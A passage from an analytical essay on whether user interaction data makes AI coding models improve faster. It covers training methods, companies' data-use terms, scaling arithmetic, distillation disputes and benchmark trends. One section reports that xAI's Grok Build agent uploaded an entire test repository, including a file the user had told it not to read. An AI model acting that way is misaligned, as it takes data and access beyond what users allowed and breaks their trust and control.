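4. A teacher model shortens this to the part that the user needed at the time of the request, such as one line or function call.
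5. A checking model removes samples with invalid or unsafe code, and those where it's unclear whether the right response was code or silence.
6. The completion model trains on predicting the remaining code from the text around the gap.

If CodeBuddy had suggested the faulty last line of `common`, Echo would take the developer's correction, `return shared`, as the right answer to the original request. Training then minimises

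−log2 P(final code | text before, text after).

Before training, this loss equals the number of bits of information in the correction. The faulty line is not a target, so Echo, unlike Span-KTO or a policy gradient, makes a mistake less likely only by making the right answer more likely.

At the time of the study, more than 10,000 Tencent Cloud developers used CodeBuddy each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day in total. The main training set contained 50,000 samples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. The starting model was a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, further trained on 500 billion tokens of code.

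The accept rate within Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among external users, it was 25.01% for a model fine-tuned on ordinary human data and 37.55% for the Echo model. The rate rose in every language that Dong and colleagues list, so the model had learned more than the habits of the company's own developers.

These gains are much larger than those Cursor reports for Composer, but their cause is less clear. During the five months, Dong and colleagues also improved how they extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the samples. They don't report a randomised comparison for the main results, so changes to the product may have contributed. Such changes can have large effects. When Microsoft stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals per user fell by 22.40% with no change to the model.

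It's also unclear how much the corrections contributed. Echo uses the final code whether the user accepted the suggestion, edited it or ignored it and typed something else. Its samples therefore mix accepted model code, corrections and ordinary human code from unfinished files. Dong and colleagues didn't train on each kind separately. A useful comparison would be to train another copy of the model on 50,000 gaps cut from finished human code and cleaned in the same way.

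As with Tab, the rise in the accept rate overstates how much more code users got from the model. Among external users, the accept rate rose by half, but the share of code that came from the model rose only from 36.05% to 40.58%. If the number and length of suggestions and the amount users typed had stayed the same, the share would have reached about 46%, so the Echo model probably made fewer or shorter suggestions. Its training data included about one sample with an empty answer for every ten with code, which encouraged it to sometimes suggest nothing.

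Dong and colleagues also trained on 30,000 to 200,000 Python samples to test the effect of more data. Performance improved overall, with some outliers that they attribute to unstable training. They measured performance with BLEU, which scores how closely the model's text matches a reference but can't show whether the code works. Even output that closely matches the user's final code may be poor, because, as they acknowledge, developers sometimes settle for a quick hack.

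### Other reports of gains

GitHub's *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026) similarly reports "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages" after training on interaction data from Microsoft employees, but it gives no figures and doesn't explain how GitHub compared the rates. The same post announces that GitHub will train on individual customers' data unless they opt out, so the company had an interest in presenting the results favourably.

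In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports a 12% higher accept rate for its completion model and 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. But GitHub had also changed the model's midtraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show what usage data added. GitHub tracks kept characters because its earlier focus on the accept rate had favoured large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

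*Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how Augment Code, another maker of coding tools, trained a reward model on how developers edit their code, using its own development data and contributions from users who had opted in. The company then trained a completion model to increase that reward. In a rare comparison with other improvements, the post equates the gain on an internal benchmark with doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, although the caption to its chart gives the latter figure as only twice as much.

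In a later breakdown of its progress, Augment Code attributes a gain of 1.3% to this training, compared with 1.5% for a better base model and 0.2% for better data curation. The largest gain, 2.6%, came from showing the model the user's recent edits when it makes a suggestion. This method also depends on users' behavior, but it works even for a company's first user, because the model can use that person's edits without training on anyone else's.

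## The argument that more users bring faster improvement

If training on users' responses improves a code model, a company with more users should be able to improve its model more. The better model should then attract more users, whose responses improve it again. Companies often call this cycle a data flywheel, and "user-data loop" is a plainer name for it. The argument has four premises:

1. A company with more users gets more data that it can train on.
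2. More of this data gives a better model.
3. A better model attracts more users.
4. Rivals can't get the same benefit in another way.

The first three claims describe the loop, and the fourth is needed for the loop to give a company an advantage. If rivals can get the same benefit in other ways, users can improve every company's model without putting any company ahead.

"Faster improvement" is also ambiguous. Take a model that fails on 40% of the tasks its users bring.

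- A better model fails less often than it would have with fewer users, for example on 36% of tasks. The gap may never widen.
- Steady improvement means that the failure rate falls by the same proportion every year. At 10% a year, it goes from 40% to 36% to 32.4%.
- Accelerating improvement means that the proportion itself grows. With cuts of 10%, 15% and 20%, the rate goes from 40% to 36%, 30.6% and 24.5%.

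A company could have the best model because of its users without any acceleration.

### Who may train on what

More users bring more training data only if they let the company train on what they do. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual Copilot users by default, after giving a month's notice in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data can include suggestions that users accept or change, code near the cursor, file names, repository structure, and ratings. GitHub excludes business and enterprise accounts, enterprise-owned repositories, and anyone who has opted out. It doesn't train on private repositories in storage, but it can train on the code that Copilot processes while an individual user works in one.

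Other companies make a similar distinction between individuals and businesses. Their terms are in Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's *Privacy and data* also gives the default for teams.

| Company | Individual users | Business customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains on their data unless they opt out | Doesn't train on their data |
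| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Trains on their data if a setting is on | Trains only if they opt in |
| OpenAI (Codex) | May train on their data unless they opt out | Trains only if they opt in |
| Cursor | May train on their data if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

A user's choice to allow or refuse training has exceptions. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI has a separate control for the full environments in which Codex works, so agreeing to share conversations doesn't determine whether it can train on those environments. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team even if the user has opted out, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* It doesn't train on answers to its short survey about how a session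 is going. Anthropic keeps individuals' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't.

A company can therefore gain users without gaining training data. For example, it might have 100,000 individual users, 60% of whom allow training. If it then signs up 100,000 business users who keep the default terms, its number of users doubles but its supply of training data stays the same. The missing data may also be some of the most valuable, because businesses own many of the large private codebases for which public benchmarks are least informative about a model's performance.

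A model can also gain users without its developer gaining much data. When someone uses Claude inside Cursor, a code editor made by another company, that company can see whether the person keeps the code. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor has agreements that generally stop model providers from storing the data or training on it. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may share prompts and limited telemetry with the provider of the chosen model.

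### Disputes over collection

Permission to collect data is separate from permission to train on it, as xAI's users discovered in July 2026. A security researcher who publishes as cereblab examined Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. (SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, later bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, but the agent in this dispute was xAI's own.) According to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*, the agent exchanged about 192 KB with the model to do its task in a 12 GB test repository. It separately uploaded 5.10 GiB of the repository, including its change history and a file that the researcher had told the agent not to read.

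Turning off the setting "Improve the model" didn't stop the upload. According to *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026), the setting covered only consent to training. The same report says there is no evidence that xAI misused the code. IBTimes UK's *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Repositories When It Only Needed Parts* reports that the company stopped the uploads with a switch on its servers. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded before then, but Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) notes that outsiders couldn't verify the deletion. If xAI kept the promise, it lost whatever training value the uploads had, so collecting more than users expect can leave a company with less data.

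Cursor's sale to SpaceX raised questions about confidential data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal investigation after Cursor engineers made a discovery in the weeks before SpaceX launched its Grok Bot agent in August 2026. An investigation does not establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX or entered a training set.

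That same month Cursor launched Origin, a service that hosts repositories and pull requests. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reports that Cursor turned it on by default for paying users without publishing data terms for it. Those terms matter because a hosting service can give Cursor data on how colleagues review a change and how long the code lasts, which an editor often can't. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, captured the editor's general terms on 9 September, after the takeover, and they still ruled out training on customer data with Privacy Mode on.

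### How much a larger user base helps

Even when a company may use the data, each addition tends to help less than the one before. A common way to describe this is a power law,

E = kD^(−0.1),

where E is the error, D is the amount of data and k is a constant. The exponent here is an assumption. It is close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), but they studied how well models predict ordinary text, and users' responses may follow a different curve.

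Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.1) = 0.933, a cut of about 7%. Ten times as much data cuts it by 21%. To halve the error, the company needs 2^10 = 1,024 times as much.

If the number of users doubles every year and each supplies the same amount of data, the error falls by 7% every year. A failure rate of 40% becomes 37.3%, then 34.8%, then 32.5%. Exponential growth in users therefore gives steady improvement and no acceleration. If the number of users stays constant, data still accumulates, but improvement slows. The second year's data doubles the total and cuts the error by 7%, while the tenth year's data adds a ninth to the total and cuts the error by 1%.

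A more favourable exponent makes the improvement larger but doesn't make it accelerate. At −0.3, each doubling cuts the error by 19%, and that percentage stays the same every year. If usage data can't fix some of the errors, the total error rate falls more slowly. For example, if it can't fix half of a 40% failure rate, the first doubling at the earlier exponent lowers the rate only to 38.7%.

The improvement can accelerate only if user growth speeds up or the model learns more from each interaction. If users double in the first year, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third, the error falls by 7%, 13% and 19%. But a company that started with a million users would then have 64 million, and another year of this pattern would take it past a billion, which is far more people than write software. A young company might grow like this, but it can't do so for long.

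A company can make each interaction more informative by changing what it records. In the earlier example with `common`, a correction carried about 60 times as much information as an acceptance. If this extra information had the same effect as 60 times as much data, recording corrections instead of acceptances would cut the error by about a third. But the company can make this change only once.

Interactions can also become less informative as the model improves. In the earlier example, the information from one response fell from 0.03 bits to 0.001 once only subtle bugs remained. By the same conversion, that would cancel nearly five doublings of the user base. A better agent may partly make up for this by attracting harder tasks, which expose failures that users never reached with the old agent. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether users can recognise those failures.

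### Faster updates and fresher data

More users also let a company collect the data for each update sooner. If an update needs 100,000 responses and users supply 10,000 an hour, collecting them takes ten hours. In this example, training, testing and releasing the new version would take another four hours, however many users there are.

| Number of users | Hours of collection | Hours per update | Updates per week |
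| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting number | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 times as many | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 times as many | 2.5 | 6.5 | 26 |
| 8 times as many | 1.25 | 5.25 | 32 |
| 100 times as many | 0.1 | 4.1 | 41 |

The first doubling of users raises the number of updates by more than half. Going from 8 times to 100 times as many users raises it by only 28%, and it can't exceed 42 a week however many users there are. If every update brings the same gain, improvement accelerates at first, until the fixed four hours make up most of the cycle. Slow responses from users add to the fixed time. Cursor's cycle for Composer takes about five hours, so more users could shorten it by a few hours at most.

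Once collection is quick, a company can use the extra responses to make each update more accurate. The returns diminish here too, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many responses.

On-policy training also reduces the value of old logs, because they record responses to earlier versions of the model. Suppose two companies have equal traffic, but one has collected data for ten years and the other for one. If old records keep their full value, the older company has ten times as much data, and under the power law the newcomer's error is 26% higher. If records lose half their value every six months, the newcomer has 75% as much useful data, and its error is only 3% higher. The older company's advantage then depends mostly on keeping its current traffic.

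Some records stay useful for longer. A correction such as `return shared` remains a good answer to the original request no matter which model wrote the faulty line. Tencent's Echo method, which trains on the code as users leave it, should therefore get more value from old logs than a method based on acceptances.

### How strongly users respond to a better model

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study this kind of competition in *Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). In their theoretical model, firms compete for customers over time, and serving customers improves a firm's product. They distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from different customers, so a new customer benefits from what earlier customers did. In within-user learning, the product gets better for a particular customer who keeps using it.

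Cursor trains Tab on everyone's acceptances, which is across-user learning. A coding assistant that remembers a team's naming rules would be using within-user learning. Only across-user learning improves the product for someone who has never tried it, which the user-data loop needs in order to attract new users. Within-user learning helps a company keep its existing users, because anyone who switches has to start again with an assistant that doesn't know their habits.

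Hagiu and Wright find that a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve. If the curve flattens early, a smaller rival can offer nearly the same quality. Customers' expectations also matter, since people may choose a product today because they expect others to use it and thereby improve it.

Critics doubt that data gives lasting protection in most markets. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018) that returns to data diminish, and that better algorithms, hardware and expertise can bring large gains without more of it. Google holds a great deal of user data, so it had an interest in that conclusion. In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019), the venture investors Martin Casado and Peter Lauten argued that as a company grows, useful new data often becomes more expensive to collect while each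 addition is worth less. Both arguments are general and predate coding agents, but Casado and Lauten's fits code well, because common requests fill the logs quickly and a company has to search many more sessions to find a rare kind of bug.

Suppose an advertising campaign brings a company 10% more users. With the exponent of −0.1, its model's error falls by about 1%. If every 1% cut in error attracts 2% more users, the better model brings in another 2%, those users lead to a further 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. The loop therefore adds a quarter to the campaign's effect and then fades. To sustain itself, it would need each 1% cut in error to attract more than 10% more users.

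Improvement accelerates more easily if a better model makes the user base grow faster and not merely larger. Suppose the growth rate is inversely proportional to the error, and users double in a year at the initial rate. After about three years, the company has ten times as many users and 21% less error. Its growth rate is 26% higher, so users multiply by 2.4 a year instead of 2, and the error falls by 8.4% a year instead of 6.7%. This acceleration is slow, and it ends as the company runs out of new developers to attract.

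Developers also choose tools for reasons other than model quality, such as price, fit with their editor and what their employer allows. Some products offer several companies' models, so a developer can change models without changing products. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said in August 2026 that OpenAI had a share of about 5% on Cursor. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* gives this as a share of customers, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* as a share of traffic. On either measure, OpenAI had only a small part of the use of a popular coding product, despite having a very large user base of its own.

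### What rivals can copy

A rival may not need feedback from the leader's users if it can train its own model on the output of the leader's model, a method called distillation. User feedback changes the code that the leader's model writes, so the rival can get some of the benefit without seeing what users accepted or corrected.

OpenAI has accused Musk's companies of breaking its rules, including by distillation. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, the company announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. It said that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. Engadget reports that Musk made the admission under cross-examination, when he said xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

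The admission shows that xAI, a well-funded rival, considered the output worth training on, but not how much it used or how much its models gained. OpenAI was in a long legal fight with Musk, so it had reasons to make the matter look as bad as possible.

The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the deadline and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models, and OpenAI got stronger protections on how the company could use them and their output. A supplier can evidently try to limit distillation by contract, but it also wants to sell access. Wider sales make more of its output available to copy, so the growth that brings in user data for improving its models also helps rivals.

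Copying takes time, so the leader keeps some advantage. If the leader's error falls by 7% a year and a rival's copy is always six months behind, the rival's error stays about 3.5% higher. The rival also needs realistic requests to send to the leader's model, and a developer's vague request for a change across 20 files is hard to invent. Without realistic requests, the copy will miss much of what the leader learned from real ones.

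Rivals can also improve their models in ways that don't involve the leader. GitHub built its first competitive edit-suggestion model with help from volunteers inside the company, and Alibaba's Qwen team used sessions from its own senior engineers. Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and so avoided most of the cost of pre-training. American companies may find it harder to use Chinese models in future. The Standard's *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that, according to two congressional committees, Cursor told them it was considering moving away from such models.

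These substitutes weaken the fourth premise most for common tasks, where a few hundred volunteers will run into the same problems as a million customers. They work less well for rare situations, such as an unusual language in an old codebase, and for learning how thousands of different people correct an agent halfway through a job. A company with many users probably has its most lasting advantage in these two areas, though it may take a long time to show up in an average benchmark score.

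### Data and money

Users' payments can help a company improve its model even if the company never trains on their data. It can spend subscription revenue on computing power, researchers, synthetic tasks or engineers paid to give feedback. The effect of this revenue is easy to mistake for the effect of user data, since both make the models of companies with the most customers improve faster.

Under the usual terms, free users can supply training data but pay no subscription, business customers pay but by default supply no training data, and paying individuals can do both. In the example of the company that signs up 100,000 business users, a price of $40 per user per month would bring in $48 million a year but no training data. If the company then used that money to improve its model, users would have caused the improvement through their payments rather than their code and corrections.

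The difference matters for the fourth premise because a rival with rich investors can match the money without having any customers, whereas records of how people respond to a particular model are harder to buy. Sometimes a company can buy those records along with the product. SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor in April 2026, exercised it in June and completed the purchase in August for $60 billion in stock. iDNES.cz's *Musk rozšiřuje své portfolio* quotes SpaceX's explanation from April, which cited the combination of Cursor's product and reach among software engineers with SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer, said to be equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips.

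Cursor had developers using its product but needed more computing power to train models, while xAI had the computing power but trailed its competitors in coding. This suggests that neither company thought users or computing power alone were enough. The price is weak evidence of the data's value, because SpaceX also acquired a business with revenue, staff and a strong position in a growing market. The Standard reports that Cursor has since helped train SpaceX's Grok models. Any improvement in those models could come from Cursor's data, its researchers' skill or the greater computing power.

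More users also need more computing power. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal from Cursor, Engadget reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had promised to keep increasing the compute that supports Claude there. A company might use 70% of its chips to answer users and 30% for training. If usage grew by 20% before it could get more chips, answering users would take 84% and leave 16% for training, little more than half as much as before. Growth can therefore slow a model's improvement until the company has used the new revenue to add hardware.

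GitHub's policy change in April 2026 offers a way to separate the two channels, because it gave the company more training data without itself bringing in more money. If the data channel is strong, suggestions should have improved more afterwards for languages and tasks common among individual users than for those found mainly in business accounts. GitHub could test this directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one with the newly available records and one without, and showing them at random to business customers, whose data neither copy had seen.

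## Whether code models have improved faster as their use has grown

Companies rarely publish comparisons of models trained with and without usage data, so outsiders have to look for the effects of the user-data loop in long-run trends. Ability and use have both risen, but each could have done so without the other. If the loop is strong, models should improve faster after use rises, and the rate of improvement should increase most at the companies whose use grew most. Researchers would also have to rule out more computing power, larger models and new training methods as explanations for the increase.

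### Ability sped up in 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures their ability on software and research tasks by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

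Progress on something close to everyday programming therefore sped up, though the exact figures are uncertain. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered older models' scores and raised those of newer models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

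The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. (Reasoning models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.)

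A user-data loop should make progress speed up gradually as users accumulate, while a new training method can cause a sudden change. The original search for a break in the trend compared one straight line with two and didn't test smooth exponential growth. Epoch AI later tested several kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic one, by checking how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures of ability showed a speed-up, and a pair of separate straight lines predicted those three best. This pattern fits the arrival of reasoning models better than it fits a user-data loop.

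Gradual changes are still hard to detect. Ho and colleagues, who published the method behind the index in December 2025, tested for a single break, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its write-up of the method that real accelerations might be more gradual.

### Use grew mostly afterwards

Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, but it is available over several years. Anthropic, whose Claude models are popular with programmers, had annualised revenue of about $1 billion in early 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026.

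Most of this growth came too late to have caused a speed-up in 2024. If it caused a further one, the best ECI score should have climbed faster in 2026 than in early 2025. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

- From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score rose from 136.6 to 150.0, or 14.8 points a year.
- From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose from 150.0 to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year.

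The two rates are almost identical, partly because of where the earlier period starts. Starting it with o1 in December 2024 instead would lower its rate to 11.5 points a year and make the later period look faster.

The time horizons show no further speed-up during 2025 either. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. That is slower than the 89-day average since 2024, although the estimate for Opus 4.5 alone could be from 170 to 729 minutes. As METR warned, even its revised test had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, so it is a poor measure of progress in 2026, when use grew most.

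### How strong the loop would have to be to show up

The index could have risen steadily even if growing use helped improve the models. In the earlier scaling example, with its exponent of −0.1, a user base that doubled every year produced steady improvement, which would also look like a straight line.

However, use has grown faster than that. If revenue tracks the amount of usable data, Todd's growth rates imply that error falls by 11% in 2024, 14% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, where equal proportional cuts count as equal steps, these cuts grow by about a third each year.

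Suppose such steps also correspond to equal numbers of ECI points, and that the frontier rose by 14 points in 2025. The expected rise in 2026 then depends on how much of the 2025 progress came from usage data:

| Share of 2025 progress from usage data | Expected rise in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 points |
| 10% | 14.5 points |
| 50% | 16.4 points |
| All | 18.8 points |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate since 2024 runs from 13 to 18 points a year, so only the last row looks clearly too high. If usage data supplied a tenth of the progress, the effect would be too small to detect in this index.

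The index also tests mathematics and general knowledge, so it would understate the effect of a loop that helped only with programming. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score 150.0 on it, but METR estimates their time horizons on software and research tasks at 320 and 214 minutes. The margins of error overlap, so the real difference may be smaller.

Another problem is that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on the ECI, which is why the essay *General capability* compares it to IQ. Going from 140 to 150 may not be the same gain in ability as going from 150 to 160. Progress on the tasks that programmers care about could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even if the ECI rises in a straight line.

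Revenue, by contrast, may have grown much faster than the amount of useful feedback. When a developer moves from a completion tool to an agent that works all day, the company earns far more from the same person. The agent's sessions contain more data, but the user doesn't necessarily make more judgements. Much of the revenue also comes from businesses, whose data AI companies don't train on by default.

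### More ability from the same compute

Algorithmic progress is the decrease over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It includes improvements in data, training methods and model design, so it should reflect any benefit from usage data or synthetic code.

The open models Qwen2-72B (Alibaba, June 2024) and Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, November 2025) make a useful comparison because their developers used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen2-72B took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, or 1.4 times as many.

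| | Qwen2-72B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | June 2024 | November 2025 |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| ECI score | 125.3 | 146.1 |
| Time horizon | 2.2 minutes | 54 minutes |

The ECI score rose by 14.7 points a year, as fast as it did for frontier models. The horizon doubled every 112 days, close to the 109 days METR found for the best models since 2024 on the same version of its test. If the two horizon estimates are wrong in opposite directions, the doubling time could be anywhere from 75 to 215 days. Even so, ability clearly rose a great deal while training compute hardly changed.

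Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely with the models chosen. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 120 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored within one point of it on the ECI. Comparing only these two models would give an implausible rate of progress, with compute requirements falling 120-fold every four months. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and Moonshot could learn from models that other companies had already trained. Grok 4 also had about twice Kimi's time horizon on METR's tasks, 110 minutes against 54, so the two models were less similar at software work than their ECI scores suggest.

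None of these figures isolates the effect of usage data. Between June 2024 and November 2025, developers of open models adopted reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, trained on far more synthetic code and distilled stronger models. The compute estimates exclude the training of those stronger models. Moonshot also had its own users, and the figures don't separate their contribution from the effects of these other changes.

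### Open-weight models have kept up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer sees little of how it is used. The developer may still learn from customers of its own hosted service, but the leading closed products have had far more paying users. If data from those users gave the closed products a growing advantage, open-weight models should have fallen further behind as those products gained users.

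Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Its ECI scores, below, show how the gap developed. The last column gives the time since a frontier model first matched or beat the open model's score.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI score | Points behind the best model | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
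| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 came unusually close because it appeared weeks after o1, when reasoning models were new. After that, the delay in months shrank while the leaders' revenue multiplied. The gap in points widened until April 2026 and then narrowed. The leaders' advantage does not appear to keep compounding in either column.

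This is stronger evidence against a lasting lead than against the loop itself. Open-weight developers may have gained some of the benefit of other companies' users indirectly, by distilling those companies' models. The ECI also relies heavily on public benchmarks, which any developer can prepare for. Closed models could have pulled ahead on long, vaguely described jobs in private codebases without changing the table much.

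### Grok 4.5, a model trained with Cursor

Grok 4.5, which xAI and Cursor trained together and released in July 2026, looks like a more direct test. It scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models.

The gain looks smaller on the ECI, which uses a different set of tests and a different scale. According to Epoch AI, the recent Grok models scored as follows:

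| Model | Released | ECI score | Points behind the best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 |

Grok 4.5 scored 4.7 points higher than Grok 4.3 Beta, but Grok 4.3 Beta was a weak starting point because it had scored lower than the model before it. Grok 4.5 beat Grok 4.20 by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error, and it was further behind the frontier than Grok 4.20 had been in February. The work with Cursor may well have helped coding more than the rest of the index, but Grok 4.5 doesn't seem to have gained a large general advantage from another company's users.

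Even a large gain in coding wouldn't show that usage data caused it. Cursor could have contributed at least three other things:

- staff who knew how to train agents with reinforcement learning
- synthetic tasks with automatic scoring
- simulated sessions that use the same tools as its product

A larger model or a longer training run could also have raised the score. To isolate the effect of Cursor's usage data, SpaceX would need to compare Grok 4.5 with an otherwise identical model trained without that data.

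Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, would be a poor test for that comparison because its tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's engineers. If training data from Cursor included the same repositories or related sessions, Grok 4.5 could have been trained on parts of the answers. A model from a company without access to that data would then start at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability. Fresh tasks from companies that don't use Cursor would avoid this problem.

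### Anthropic's models sped up more than OpenAI's

Use grew at very different rates at the two leading companies. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue grew by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's by about 10 times. If growth in use strongly speeds up the progress of models, Anthropic's progress should have sped up more.

Epoch AI's scores support at least the direction of that prediction. The table shows how many points per year each company's best ECI score rose before and after autumn 2025. The earlier period begins in early 2024, with Claude 3 Opus for Anthropic and GPT-4 Turbo for OpenAI.

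| Company | Before | After, up to its latest best model | After, up to 1 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 16.8 |
| OpenAI | 15.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |

Ending the trend line at a company's latest best-scoring model overstates its rate of improvement, because the line ends just after a jump. Extending the line to September includes the months without a better score. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.7 or 1.3, depending on the method, while OpenAI's rose by one method and fell by the other.

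METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses much better data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and saw scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

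Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

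The unreleased models help explain why the acceleration is harder to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and its rate otherwise stayed the same. Infobae reports that a slightly earlier Anthropic document gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

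This is the best evidence so far that any company's models have improved faster as their use grew, but METR mostly attributes the acceleration to something other than users.

### Models that speed up their developers' research

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's researchers working faster because they use Claude, though it calls the number very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Todd's revenue loop, in which sales pay for more compute, therefore doesn't explain the acceleration through larger training runs, but sales may have paid for the many agents that now assist with research.

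These figures leave little of the speedup to be explained by usage data. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI assistance explains 80% of the increase, everything else together makes it 20% faster. That 20% would have to include the effects of usage data, better training methods, a larger staff and any change in how well the index measures ability. The list of evidence that thezvi quotes from METR includes algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on agents, but not the amount of feedback from customers.

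Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

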